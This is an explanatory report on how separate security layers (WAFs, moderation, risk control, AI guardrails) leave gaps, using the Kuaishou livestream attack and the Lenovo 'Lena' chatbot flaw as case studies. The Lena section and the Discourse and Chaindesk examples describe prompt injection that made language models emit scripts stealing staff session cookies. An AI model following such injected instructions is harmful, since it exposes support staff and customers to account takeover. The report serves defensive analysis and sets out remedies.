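# Gaps between web firewalls, content moderation and risk control in AI and online services

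## What firewalls, content moderation, risk control and AI guardrails each inspect

A website that lets people open accounts, post material, pay for things or talk to a chatbot usually runs several safety layers. Each is a system that inspects part of the service's activity and can allow, block, alter or flag it. Four kinds are common. A web application firewall (WAF) checks web requests against rules for known attack patterns before they reach the application. Content moderation, both automatic and human, checks text, images, audio or video against a content policy. Risk control scores accounts, devices, payments and behaviour for signs of fraud, automation or abuse. An AI guardrail is separate from the AI model and checks the model's inputs or outputs.

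Each layer receives only some of the information about what a user is doing, so an attack split across layers can pass all of them even when each works as intended.

### Web application firewalls

When a browser opens a page or submits a form, it sends a request containing a path that names the page, headers that describe the browser and the connection, and often a body with whatever the user typed. The web application firewall (WAF) sits in front of the application and checks each request and response. Security or network engineers usually run it.

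*Rethinking Web Application Firewalls* (Brandner, 2026) breaks a WAF rule into three operations. The parse step takes one piece of the request and puts it into a standard form, for instance by decoding characters that the browser encoded for a web address. The match step compares the result with a pattern. If the pattern fits, the action step blocks the request or takes a milder action. One very simple rule in the Core Rule Set (CRS), a widely used open-source collection of about 700 rules, matches if the header that gives the length of the request body contains anything other than digits.

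According to *Anomaly Scoring*, the CRS project's guide to its method, each rule match adds between 2 and 5 points to a running total, depending on severity, rather than blocking the request directly. Once all the request rules have run, the WAF denies the request if the total has reached a threshold, normally 5. It then scores the response separately. Raising the threshold reduces false blocks (legitimate requests that a layer stops), but it weakens protection against some attacks more than others. More than 50 rules cover SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into an input field, so a real attempt can easily score 15 or 20. A rare protocol attack may match only one rule, score 5 and stay below the raised threshold.

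Visitors wait while the WAF inspects each request, so it has to finish within milliseconds. Brandner measured an average delay of 4.6 milliseconds per request with the full rule set, which made a bare test server more than six times slower. Pattern matching accounted for under a tenth of that delay, and most of the rest came from tracking state between rules. With so little time per request, a WAF can do little querying of other systems.

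### Content moderation

Content moderation inspects individual items, such as posts, comments, pictures and videos. Meta (2022) says that on Facebook and Instagram, a model predicts whether an item breaks a particular policy, such as the one on hate speech. A separate system then uses the prediction to decide whether to delete the item, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. Services usually base such decisions on thresholds. For example, a service might automatically delete items with a predicted chance of violation above 0.95, send those between 0.6 and 0.95 to reviewers, and leave the rest alone.

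Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) explains that software routes each item to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. The software then ranks the queue so that posts about terrorism or suicide and violations that are spreading fast come first. Meta found that under an earlier arrangement, reviewers often spent too much time on mild or plainly harmless material.

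AI now makes more of the first moderation decisions. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that people still write policy and decide final appeals over disabled accounts, but that one new system stops 5,000 attempts a day to trick users into giving up their login details, none of which any review team had caught before. Stopping these attempts is also fraud prevention, which blurs the border between moderation and risk control.

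A service can remove a post after publication, so moderation can be slower than a WAF, and a person can review hard cases. Live video does not allow that delay, as in the December 2025 attack on the livestreams of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. A trust and safety department usually does this work, enforcing rules that policy and legal teams write. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) lists fraud among that department's duties, along with abuse and self-harm content. Arrangements vary considerably between companies, though, and *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) notes that firms often assemble these teams ad hoc.

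### Risk control

Risk control assesses events, such as logins or payments, using information about the account and device behind them, and makes little use of what the user writes. *Trackly* (2026) describes a simple version. The software reduces stable details of the browser and machine (screen size, fonts, hardware) to a short code, called a device fingerprint, that it can recognise later. It also calculates how fast someone would have had to travel between two successive logins, and detects bursts of rapid actions. Each warning sign has a weight, and the system adds these weights to produce a score. It raises an alert at 0.3 and flags the user as suspicious at 0.5. If an operator gave a new device and rapid actions a weight of 0.2 each, a new customer who acted quickly would score 0.4, enough to raise an alert but not to be flagged.

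Commercial systems use many more signals. Stripe's *How we built it* describes Radar, the payment company's fraud detector, which assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds and wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Roughly one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. A million payments would therefore include about 1,000 frauds and lead to about 1,000 false blocks, so even if Radar caught every fraud, about half the payments it blocked would be legitimate. This is why fraud teams, who normally run risk control, hesitate to act on a single suspicious sign. Stripe has since added a score for the likelihood that a bot made the payment.

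### AI guardrails

A guardrail judges a prompt, a response, or the two together. When a user sends a prompt, an input guardrail may score it first, and the model answers only if the score is acceptable. An output guardrail may then score the answer before the service releases or withholds it. Among other things, the input check looks for prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. The output check is there to catch harmful answers to innocent-looking prompts. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) defines an output rule under which the user receives the model's answer *y* if its risk score *S*(*y*) is at or below a threshold *τ*, and nothing otherwise.

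The right value of *τ* depends on the product. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail of the same name that scores content from 0 to 100 and treats it as unsafe from 20 upwards under a strict policy, 40 under a moderate one and 60 under a loose one. A response scoring 50 is therefore acceptable only under the loose policy. Older guardrails perform poorly when the policy changes. Even after Ding and colleagues retuned the threshold for each policy, one leading model's accuracy on prompts (measured by F1, which combines misses and false alarms) was 19.2% lower under its worst policy than under its best.

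Speed varies more here than in any other layer. Kumar and colleagues timed small classifiers at about 0.04 seconds and large language models, told to reason step by step, at more than 8 seconds. Their employer sells some of the guardrails they compared, so the accuracy rankings need some caution, but bias is unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference in delay. The group that builds the chatbot often runs the guardrail too, or rents one from the company that supplies the model.

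### One ordinary action, four records

For example, a person might open an account on a marketplace, ask its chatbot to write a short advertisement with a link, and tell the chatbot to publish it. If the service runs its layers separately, the records would typically look like this.

| Layer | Fields it records | Fields it never receives |
|---|---|---|
| WAF | Path, any rule that matched, the text that matched | Account age, past behaviour, what the chatbot does next |
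| Risk control | Account age, device fingerprint, network address, timing of actions | Wording of the chat, page behind the link |
| AI guardrail | Prompt, chatbot's answer, risk score | Device, network address, other accounts on that device |
| Content moderation | Published text and link, user reports | Original request, prompt behind the post, device signals |

The WAF may well have no record of this request, because CRS rules typically log only what they match, and nothing about the request is malformed. The publication happens between two of the company's own servers, so it may never pass through the WAF. To reconstruct the whole action, an investigator would need an identifier that all four systems had stored, and separately built systems often don't share one.

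### Why the layers grew apart

Cybersecurity and fraud prevention began as responses to different threats. In *As automated attacks ramp up, cybersecurity and fraud prevention shouldn't be two different worlds*, Rockel (2024) interviewed Gavin Reid, security chief at the bot-defence company HUMAN Security. Reid says large American banks started with teams for robberies and cheque fraud and only later added groups for hacking. He blames company politics and organisation charts for keeping the two sides apart. Most large financial institutions now have a "fusion center" where the two sides work together, though they keep their separate structures.

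Separate teams also develop different goals. In *One threat, two responses*, an article for the card network Mastercard, Burney (2025) notes that security teams measure how quickly they contain an intrusion, while fraud teams measure losses and customer satisfaction. The word "compromise" can mean a break-in at the bank to one team and a stolen customer account to the other. Burney reports that 60% of fraud and risk executives learn of a breach only after the losses have begun. Mastercard sells threat intelligence to address this problem, so the figure is best treated as a rough indication.

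Separate budgets and suppliers help keep the layers apart. *Building and Governing AI Systems* reports that several companies dissolved or sharply cut their trust and safety teams in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, which shows that one layer can shrink while the others keep their funding. A company may buy its WAF from the network that delivers its web pages, its fraud score from a payment processor and its guardrail from a model provider. The scores from these products cannot be meaningfully combined. For example, Cloudflare, a large WAF supplier, uses a default threshold of 40 for its version of the shared firewall rules, and FlexGuard's moderate threshold is also 40, but the two numbers are unrelated.

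Privacy law is a further constraint. *Web Technologies Security in the AI Era* (Hosain, Shuvo and colleagues, 2025) lists limits on how much personal data a defence may collect and how long it may keep it. These limits directly affect signals like cursor movements and device fingerprints. *Defragging Trust & Safety* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) identifies privacy, perceptions of regulation and scarce resources as obstacles to sharing between companies. It is less clear how far the same concerns limit sharing between two teams inside one company.

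A WAF must also respond within a few milliseconds, so it cannot wait eight seconds for a language model or a day for a reviewer. Hosain and colleagues describe a partial solution in which responses escalate from silent observation to slowing a user down, asking for extra proof of identity, and finally blocking them. A fast layer can then respond mildly when evidence is limited and save harsher responses until it has more.

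### What a firewall cannot learn from a request

Some attacks, such as those that exploit access-control flaws, get past a layer because the information needed to detect them is elsewhere. An application should check that a user is allowed to open a record each time they request it. If the programmers forget this check on one page, any logged-in user can read other people's records by requesting them. These requests are well formed and carry a valid login. Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Non-Intrusive Traffic Analysis Framework for Authorization Risk Detection and Coordinated Response* that a web application firewall (WAF) cannot automatically determine whether user A is entitled to object B.

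Ndebugre (2026), in *BACGUARD*, measured the consequences on VAmPI, a practice application with deliberate flaws. Without protection, 98% of the attacks succeeded. A WAF with the Core Rule Set blocked 40% of the attacks and broke 25% of legitimate requests. The test was too small for these percentages to be taken as typical of WAFs. Ndebugre repeated five attack scenarios 30 times, so a WAF that stopped the same two scenarios every time would score exactly 40%, and the legitimate traffic for the WAF test was only four requests per run. But the cause of the failure is general, because the database records ownership and the request does not contain that information.

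BACGUARD, Ndebugre's alternative, is a proxy, a program that all traffic to the application passes through. It identifies the user from the login token, looks up the record's owner in the application's own database, and then checks whether a rule allows that user to perform the requested action on the record. A false claim of ownership in the request has no effect, because the proxy takes ownership from the database. A language model handles the few cases that fixed rules leave open, mainly responses that might leak another user's data. This combination blocked all 150 attacks and none of 810 legitimate requests. A single language-model agent that judged every request blocked 83% of the attacks and 7.9% of the legitimate traffic.

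Ndebugre also gave the same ownership facts to Open Policy Agent, a standard rule engine, which then matched the results of BACGUARD's fixed rules. The gain therefore came from access to the right data, and the decision method hardly mattered.

The proxy needs permission to read the application's database, which an outside WAF supplier may never get. Ownership is also an unreliable test of permission, because people share records. In one set of artificial cases, a rule that admitted only owners rejected three of five legitimate users, and Ndebugre had to let the system abstain when the database didn't make clear whether a user had permission. Most decisions took about a millisecond, but in a test with 300 simultaneous requests, a tenth of which went to the language model, throughput fell from 232 to 42 requests per second.

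Lin and colleagues try to do without the database. Their system monitors traffic and keeps track of which records each user has properly opened before. It caught 998 of 1,000 staged violations and flagged none of 1,000 normal requests. Scripts generated all of this traffic on the researchers' own test site, so these results are weak evidence of how well the system would work in real use. A more informative result is that the F1 score dropped from 99.9% to 81.3% when they removed the history of earlier access.

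### Three kinds of gap

A *coverage gap* exists when no layer checks for an attack. The forgotten ownership check is an example, because the WAF lacks the necessary data and the other three layers look for other things. Combining their signals would help little, since none of them has the information needed to identify the attack, so the remedy is to add a new check.

In a *weak-signal gap*, each layer has relevant evidence, but too little to justify a block. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) shows how much more reliable such evidence can become when it is combined across accounts. He and Loh work at Grab, a platform for rides and other services, and re-examined two past frauds there. In a case of promotion abuse, one simple warning sign was right about only 16% of the accounts that showed it. They reasoned that fraudsters can create accounts cheaply but need merchants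 to turn the proceeds into money, and that merchant accounts are costly to set up. So they counted how often the sign appeared among each merchant's customers and looked for merchants far above the normal rate. One customer with a tampered phone may be a coincidence, for example, but 990 out of 1,000 at the same shop are not. This raised precision above 91% and found more than 99% of the known fraudsters.

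Their other case is closer to combining signals from different layers, since a sign of device tampering exposed a credit card fraud. Checking for the sign caught every known fraudster who showed it, but only 55.9% of known fraudsters did. Combining signals cannot recover what no layer recorded, and its value against joint misses (attacks that every layer lets through) also depends on how often the layers fail on the same cases.

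A *response gap* occurs when a layer detects an attack but cannot act in time, for example because the review queue is too long or another team controls the enforcement point, where a safety decision takes effect. Sharing information does not necessarily close this gap. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) simulated several institutions sharing coded device fingerprints, so that a fraud ring confirmed at one bank would be flagged at the next. Most of the ring's activity took place before any institution had confirmed it, and faster confirmation mattered more than the choice of identifier.

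## The attack on Kuaishou's livestreams in December 2025

On the evening of 22 December 2025, attackers filled livestreams on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou with pornographic and violent video. Kuaishou banned some of the accounts, but new ones kept appearing, and after nearly two hours the company closed all livestreaming. Kuaishou detected at least part of the attack but could not stop it in time, so the failure looks like a response gap. It is much harder to tell how far the separation between safety layers contributed, because Kuaishou does not appear to have published a technical account of the attack.

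### The evening of 22 December

Kuaishou has more than 400 million daily users and competes with Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The attack began at around 10 pm, according to Kuaishou's *Voluntary Announcement* (2025) to the Hong Kong stock exchange. *‘Has Kuaishou gone mad?’* (Ng, 2025), which draws on Chinese media reports, describes explicit streams appearing in people's feeds over the next two hours. Some reportedly attracted tens of thousands of viewers. One user complained that reporting the streams was useless. Others recorded the streams and sent the videos to friends on WeChat, a separate messaging app, where Kuaishou's moderators could not remove them.

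Li (2025), in *AI-powered cyberattack on Kuaishou exposes need to bolster defenses*, reported that Qi-Anxin, a Chinese cybersecurity firm that tracked the attack, put its length at 90 minutes, which would mean it ended at about 11:30 pm. Chinese media placed the shutdown at around midnight, and by then legitimate streams had disappeared along with the illegal ones. Lv (2025), in *Kuaishou’s Shares Slide After Hackers Flood Livestreams With Explicit Content*, reported that livestreaming began to return at about 2 am on 23 December. The rest of the app kept working throughout. Kuaishou's shares fell by as much as 6% that day and closed 3.5% down, while the app climbed to second place among free apps in Apple's Chinese store.

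### Who established what

Kuaishou has confirmed only the outline of the attack. In its announcement of 23 December, it said when the attack happened, that livestreaming was the target and that it had told the police. It did not give the method, the cause or the number of accounts involved. In its apology after a fine in February 2026, the company also admitted that its emergency response had been late.

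The regulator found that Kuaishou had been slow to address vulnerabilities in its systems and had failed to stop illegal content immediately. These findings carry more weight than outside commentary because the regulator's investigators could presumably demand internal records. But the published findings do not identify the vulnerabilities or explain how the attackers used them.

Almost everything else comes from security firms and other outside experts. The often repeated figure of about 17,000 bot accounts comes from Qi-Anxin, and Li's report does not explain how the firm counted them. Qi-Anxin also claimed that the attack compromised user data, but this claim appears in neither Kuaishou's announcement nor the regulator's reported findings. Wang Liejun, an expert at the firm, wrote that the attackers posted dozens of illegal items per second. The news site TechNode attributed a similar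 figure to Kuaishou, but the company's stock exchange announcement does not include one. Qi-Anxin sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that platforms rely too heavily on manual defences.

The evidence that the attackers used AI is weak, although Li's headline calls the attack "AI-powered". Francis Fong, honorary president of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation, told Li that the streams probably showed AI-generated faces or looped recordings. Qi-Anxin described prerecorded videos, which an ordinary script can play. Peng Gen, who runs a Beijing security company, reportedly considered the technology unsophisticated. This comes from an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's *Kuaishou Halts Livestreams After Moderation Failure Floods Platform With Explicit Content* (2025), which is weaker evidence than a direct quotation.

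### From registration to the ban

Risk control probably had the best chance of detecting the attack early. Li reports that a very large number of newly registered accounts started broadcasting at the same time. Each account on its own might have looked like an ordinary new user. Fong suspects that the attackers used automated services to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, and hid their locations by routing traffic through networks of hacked home devices. The traffic would then have come from home internet addresses, which a platform cannot block without also blocking real customers.

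These disguises do not hide the timing, so a system that counted first broadcasts by new accounts each minute would probably have shown a sharp jump at 10 pm. He and Loh similarly found fraudsters at Grab by looking for clusters of weak signs. Kuaishou has not said whether it kept such a count.

Kuaishou also has not explained when the attackers registered the accounts or how they obtained permission to broadcast. Since 2016, Chinese rules have required platforms to check livestreamers' identity documents. If Qi-Anxin's count is right, the attackers needed thousands of bought or stolen identities, or a way around the check. Experts also told Li that stolen accounts, leaks by insiders or unauthorised use of internal systems were possible, but there is no public evidence for any of these.

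The next step is the streaming interface, which accepts broadcasts. Typically, the app asks to start a stream, the platform checks that the account may broadcast, and the app uploads video to an address the platform supplies. A WAF could inspect the initial request, but a bot with a valid account can send the same request as a person. The video often travels over a separate connection that the WAF does not inspect.

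A flaw in the streaming interface might have let the attackers skip the permission check. If so, Kuaishou's records should contain streams with no matching approval. The regulator's finding about vulnerabilities is consistent with this, but neither the regulator nor Kuaishou has publicly identified the interface as the weak point.

Kuaishou's moderation system had access to the video, audio and user reports. Prerecorded video should be relatively easy to detect, because software can recognise further copies once someone has identified the first, although edits to the file make this harder. Caixin Global's digest says Kuaishou combines automated and human review and uses large language models. It is unclear what the automated review did that evening. Kuaishou needed better detection if the software missed the streams, but better detection would have made little difference if the software flagged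 them and nobody acted.

Kuaishou is known to have first banned individual accounts, which was too slow, and then closed livestreaming for everyone, which worked but also blocked every legitimate broadcaster. A middle course would have been to suspend broadcasting only for recently created accounts. The streaming system would need each account's age, which risk control normally holds. Fong recommends a permanent version, in which new accounts have limited access until their behaviour shows that they are genuine. That would inconvenience every honest newcomer, so a temporary rule for emergencies may be easier to justify. Kuaishou has not disclosed whether it had such a rule, or who had the authority to close livestreaming.

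### How a review queue falls behind

Wang argued that dozens of illegal items per second are far more than human moderators can handle, and that platforms end up banning accounts one by one as new ones appear. If *a* items arrive each second and the platform reviews and removes a smaller number, *r*, the backlog after *t* seconds is (*a* − *r*) × *t*.

The following figures are illustrative, since Kuaishou has published neither rate. If 30 illegal items arrived per second (one reading of "dozens") for 90 minutes, or 5,400 seconds, the total would be 162,000 items.

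| Items removed per second | Backlog after 90 minutes | Time to clear it once arrivals stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 108,000 | 3 hours |
| 20 | 54,000 | 45 minutes |
| 25 | 27,000 | 18 minutes |
| 30 | 0 | None |

Even a platform that removed 25 items per second, five-sixths of what arrived, would end with 27,000 illegal items still online. At 10 removals per second, the backlog would reach 12,000 after ten minutes. If moderators worked through the queue in order, a stream that started then would wait 20 minutes for review, and thousands of people could watch it in that time.

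Adding reviewers helps, but it is expensive because a platform would have to keep them available for an attack that might come once in several years. If each decision takes 20 seconds, making 10 decisions per second requires 200 people working without a break, and making 30 per second requires 600. Real queues also contain legitimate material that users or software have flagged by mistake, so the platform would need even more people.

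Qi-Anxin's two figures suggest that banning accounts would take less work than reviewing every item. If 17,000 accounts appeared evenly over 90 minutes, about three arrived each second. At 30 items per second, each account would have posted nine or ten items on average. A platform that banned each account at its first violation would prevent most of those items, and the same 200 reviewers could keep up. If all 17,000 accounts started at once, however, the reviewers would need 28 minutes to ban them all. Software that could identify the accounts as a group might ban them much faster.

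The figures are too rough for a more precise reconstruction. "Dozens" per second may have been a peak rather than an average, and the items may have included posts other than livestreams. If the attackers mostly started one long stream per account, the arrival rate was closer to three per second than 30, which makes a shortage of reviewers a less convincing explanation.

### The fine and its aftermath

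On 6 February 2026, the Beijing Cyberspace Administration, the city's internet regulator, fined Kuaishou 119.1 million yuan, about $17 million. *Video platform hit with fine by Beijing cyberspace authorities* (Cao, 2026) reports the regulator's two main findings, that Kuaishou had not promptly addressed system vulnerabilities and security risks and that it had not acted immediately to halt or remove illegal content.

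The official notice cited China's Cybersecurity Law and Administrative Penalty Law, according to the summary in MLex's *Chinese app Kuaishou fined 119.1 million yuan for cybersecurity, content lapses* (2026). The notice also ordered Kuaishou to correct the problems by a deadline and hold those responsible to account. The legal scholar Li Huaisheng had warned in December that a platform in this position could be both a victim and a violator.

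The fine was small for a company of Kuaishou's size, at about 0.08% of its 2025 revenue of 142.8 billion yuan (*Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*). It was the third penalty for Kuaishou and its subsidiaries in six months, according to the digest accompanying Caixin Global's *Kuaishou Hit With $17 Million Fine After Livestreaming Breakdown* (2026). The other two were for inappropriate content in Kuaishou's list of popular searches and violations of e-commerce law.

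Kuaishou apologised on the day of the fine. Marketing-Interactive's *Kuaishou fined RMB$119.1m for failing to curb pornographic content* reports that the company blamed "technical management issues" for its late emergency response. In December it had told investors that it started its emergency plan "at the first instance". The two statements could both be true if staff started the plan quickly but took too long to carry it out. Kuaishou also said it had reviewed its risk awareness, security infrastructure, emergency response and internal management, and had begun to correct the problems it found.

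Kuaishou has published few details of those corrections. The results announcement mentions an upgrade in late 2025 to the software that interprets videos and livestreams, but credits it with keeping users on the app for longer and does not mention safety. A press release on the company's environmental and social report, Kuaishou (2026), lists security certificates, formal evaluations of 23 systems and security training for more than 35,000 employees, but does not mention the attack. Kuaishou's *Assisting Police in Solving Over 2,000 Fraud Cases* (2026) describes updated risk control models and more data sharing, but these are meant to combat fraud. None of these documents shows whether Kuaishou could now end a similar attack sooner.

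### Did separation cause the failure?

Slow management is the explanation with the most direct support. Kuaishou admitted that it responded late, and the regulator reached the same conclusion. Closing livestreaming, the measure that finally worked, did not require reviewing any videos, so a shortage of moderators cannot explain why it came so late. Livestreaming earned 9.6 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, as Lv reports, or an average of about 4.3 million yuan per hour. Evenings are probably busier, and a shutdown also interrupts sales by merchants, but the direct cost of closing 90 minutes earlier would likely still have been far less than the fine.

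There are two reasons for caution. Kuaishou made its admission on the day of the penalty, when it had a strong incentive to agree with the regulator. And a slow response explains why the attack lasted so long, but not how thousands of accounts were able to start broadcasting.

Too little review capacity probably made the attack worse, which fits reports that new accounts replaced the ones Kuaishou banned. Li Huaisheng suggested another kind of overload, a "CC attack", in which a flood of apparently normal requests exhausts a platform's computing resources. But the servers are less likely than the moderation system to have run out of capacity, because the illegal streams played to large audiences and Kuaishou's other services kept working.

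A single unpatched flaw could explain how the accounts got on air, and the regulator's finding about "system vulnerabilities" gives this some support. However, the phrase may not refer to one particular bug, because it closely follows a general duty in the Cybersecurity Law, which requires operators to deal promptly with vulnerabilities, viruses and intrusions. If there was such a bug, fixing it might have prevented the attack without connecting the layers more closely.

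The argument that the attack succeeded because risk control and moderation were separate is mostly inference. Risk control would normally have data on the burst of broadcasts from new accounts, while moderation would have the prohibited video. Together, this evidence could have justified suspending all the new accounts within minutes. But no published evidence shows that Kuaishou's systems failed to share it. Risk control may have missed the accounts entirely, or the moderators may have received a warning and lacked the authority to act. Kuaishou's internal logs could probably settle the question. Separation would be a convincing cause if the logs showed that risk control had marked the accounts as suspicious before or soon after 10 pm, and that this warning never reached the people or software deciding which streams to stop.

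## Lenovo's support chatbot and the script that reached staff browsers

In August 2025, researchers at Cybernews, an online security news site, disclosed a flaw in Lena, the customer-service chatbot on Lenovo's website. A single message from a customer could lead the chatbot to include web code in its answer. Lenovo's server saved the code with the conversation, and when a support agent opened the chat, the agent's browser ran it. The code could then send the agent's session cookie to a server outside Lenovo. A session cookie identifies a logged-in user to a website, so someone who copies it can often use the account without a password.

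This is cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in another person's browser as if the website had sent it. Attackers traditionally write the script themselves and hide it in something like a comment or a profile, but with Lena, prompt injection made the model generate it.

### What Cybernews found and Lenovo fixed

The AI Incident Database's *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) reproduces the Cybernews report. Lena ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the message was about 400 characters long. The researchers captured session cookies when a browser opened the conversation. They wrote that an agent's cookie would give access to the support system, and potentially to customers' current and past chats, but they did not report logging in with one. They also thought an attacker might be able to run commands on Lenovo's computers, but they did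 not test this. It is much less certain, because browsers normally prevent web page scripts from running commands on the machine.

According to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot*, the researchers found the flaw on 22 July and told Lenovo the same day. Lenovo acknowledged the report on 6 August and had dealt with the flaw by 18 August, when Cybernews published its findings. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) quotes a Lenovo statement that the disclosure allowed a fix "without putting our customers at risk". The statement does not describe the fix.

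Neither Cybernews nor Lenovo reported that anyone had exploited the flaw. The OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks*, an entry in an automated news monitor, classes the case as an incident in which harm occurred. But software generated that label, and according to another label on the same page, the article covered does not specify an actual breach. Because the server kept the code in its chat history, Lenovo could have searched old conversations for earlier attempts, but its statement does not mention such a search.

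### Four forms of the same text

The attack began as a customer message, which a WAF and an input guardrail would normally inspect and correctly treat as untrusted. Cybernews's description suggests that the message contained some of the code it asked for, so a WAF might have matched it. But a model can also write code from a plain-language description, which may leave the WAF nothing to match. The input guardrail looks for prompt injection, but a request for an answer in a particular format is not obviously an attack, because honest customers also ask for tables and lists.

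The second form was the model's output, which a guardrail would normally check for harmful content. Lena's answer combined a harmless reply about a laptop with executable markup, the code that tells a browser how to build a page. A filter trained to judge meaning could easily pass it. Developers may also regard the answer as the company's own text because it comes from the company's chatbot. The WAF's response check would not help much, because web pages normally consist of markup and scripts.

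Lenovo's server then saved the answer with the rest of the conversation. Often no layer inspects text at this point. Support chats are private, so content moderation would not normally cover them. Software that loads the conversation later receives a record from the company's own database, with nothing to show that a customer dictated part of it.

Saving the conversation also made the attack much more useful to an attacker. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) analyses a simpler version, in which the chat window displays the model's answer immediately and the script runs in the browser of the person who asked. An attacker gains little by stealing their own cookie. With Lena, the attacker could ask for a human agent, who would then open the saved conversation on another computer.

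The last form was the page that the agent's browser rendered from the stored conversation. Chrome for Developers' *Content Security Policy* explains that browsers treat all the code on a page as a legitimate part of the site, so the script ran with the same access to the page as Lenovo's own code. It sent the cookie directly from the agent's browser to the outside server, so the request would not have passed through a WAF in front of Lenovo's website. Risk control systems might have flagged the cookie if it later appeared on an unfamiliar device, but they mainly score customers, and Lenovo has not said whether one covered its support staff.

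### Why the check belongs at the display

An input filter runs before the model has written the code. A later filter could examine the code, but whether text is dangerous depends on where it will appear. The same characters can be harmless in a plain-text email and executable in a web page. The *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, makes this argument against relying on filters for incoming requests. Such a filter cannot detect whether the application will place a value in the body of a page or inside a script, which need different protection. OWASP does not recommend WAFs for preventing XSS, and advises developers to make text safe as close as possible to the point of display.

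For chatbots, the first step is to treat the model's output as untrusted. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model like any other user. In one of its examples, which is almost identical to the Lena attack, a crafted prompt makes a model return a script that runs in a victim's browser because the application did not clean the output.

The main remedy is output encoding, which replaces characters that have a special meaning in web code. For example, `<` normally opens a tag, an instruction to the browser. Encoding turns it into `&lt;`, which the browser only displays as a less-than sign. If the support console had encoded Lena's answer, the agent would have seen odd-looking text and no script would have run, however the attacker worded the prompt.

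Encoding also disables harmless formatting, so a chatbot that displays bold text or links needs a sanitiser instead, which removes dangerous markup and keeps the rest. The sanitiser needs regular updates as browsers change, and developers can make its output unsafe by altering it afterwards.

A website's content security policy tells the browser which code it may run and where it may load material from. A strict policy would have blocked Lena's script, which was written directly into the page. But policies are easy to get wrong, and a site that allows such scripts for convenience loses this protection. *Content Security Policy Level 3*, the specification from the web standards body W3C, describes the policy as an extra defence that does not replace encoding.

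OWASP's *HttpOnly* describes a setting that prevents scripts from reading a cookie. It was first available in 2002, and all modern browsers support it. The researchers' script read session cookies, so those cookies evidently lacked this protection. Even with this setting, the script could still have changed what the agent saw, recorded keystrokes or opened a fake login page.

| Remedy, correctly configured | Could the script run in the agent's browser? | Could it read the session cookie? |
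|---|---|---|
| Encoding before display | No | No |
| Sanitisation before display | No | No |
| Strict content security policy | No | No |
| HttpOnly setting on the cookie | Yes | No |
| Limits on customers' messages | Possibly | Possibly |

None of these remedies requires a new security product. The first four are changes to the application or its settings. OWASP notes that a WAF can add the HttpOnly setting if developers cannot change the application, so even a WAF that did not detect the attack could have prevented the cookie theft.

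The final row is weaker. Cybernews recommended limiting the length and characters of customers' messages, along with the other measures. But the researchers' prompt was about 400 characters, which is not long for a support question, and a character filter would not stop the model from writing code from an ordinary description. If Lenovo only blocked prompts like the researchers', a different prompt might still work.

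### The same flaw in other products

In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 105 studies to find out how language models affect older web vulnerabilities. They matched each of the ten risks in OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications with the closest older kind of attack. They compared how the attacker's influence enters, how the system processes it, which security boundary it crosses and what harm results. Improper output handling, the category that fits Lena, corresponds to older flaws in which one program fails to make text safe before another executes it as a web page, database query or system command. Singh and colleagues concluded that language models amplify the old risks rather than replace them.

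The review is better evidence of how the flaw works than of how common it is. Singh and colleagues searched for combinations such as "XSS + LLM" and looked for the nearest older equivalent of each risk, so it is not surprising that they found ten. A single author classified all the studies, which they acknowledge as a source of bias, and some of the studies had not been peer reviewed.

Individual vulnerabilities in real products are more convincing. The closest parallel is in Discourse, open-source forum software. NIST's *CVE-2026-27740 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes an AI tool that helped moderators sort flagged posts. Discourse displayed the model's raw output in the staff review queue. An attacker could use the tool against staff by writing a post that made the model produce a script, which ran when a moderator or administrator opened the flagged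 item. Discourse's developers released a patch. The entry classifies the flaw as ordinary XSS, with a medium severity score of 5.1 out of 10, whereas Cybernews had called the Lena vulnerabilities "critical".

A similar flaw became public on 22 July 2025, the day Cybernews found the one in Lena. *CVE-2025-51859* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes the flaw in Chaindesk, a service for building chatbots. The attacker created a chatbot whose operator instructions told the model to put scripts in its answers. The scripts ran in the browsers of people who used the chatbot or followed a link to a saved conversation. A filter that looked only for users trying to override the operator would not have helped, because the malicious instructions came from the operator.

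If a chatbot plugin displayed output unsafely, every site that used it would have the same flaw as Lenovo's chatbot. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) studied prompt injection in third-party chatbot plugins, which owners of WordPress or Shopify sites can install without building a chatbot themselves.

Security practitioners nevertheless seem less worried about output handling than before. It was fifth in OWASP's 2025 list and is last in the 2026 edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The ranking depends heavily on practitioners' opinions, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the flaw has become rarer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that prompt injection would not make the list if the ranking were based only on recorded incidents. In the new edition, OWASP also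 advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model's outputs can reach, as encoding Lena's answers would have done.

### What monitoring could add

Singh and colleagues propose a framework that monitors and controls six parts of a system. It checks the meaning of incoming requests, keeps the operator's instructions separate from users' text, and watches the model's responses for unusual patterns. It also treats every output as untrusted until it is verified, restricts which tools and data the model can use, and tracks behaviour over time for signs of misuse or coordinated attacks. They do not test the framework, but illustrate it with an assistant that retrieves company reports.

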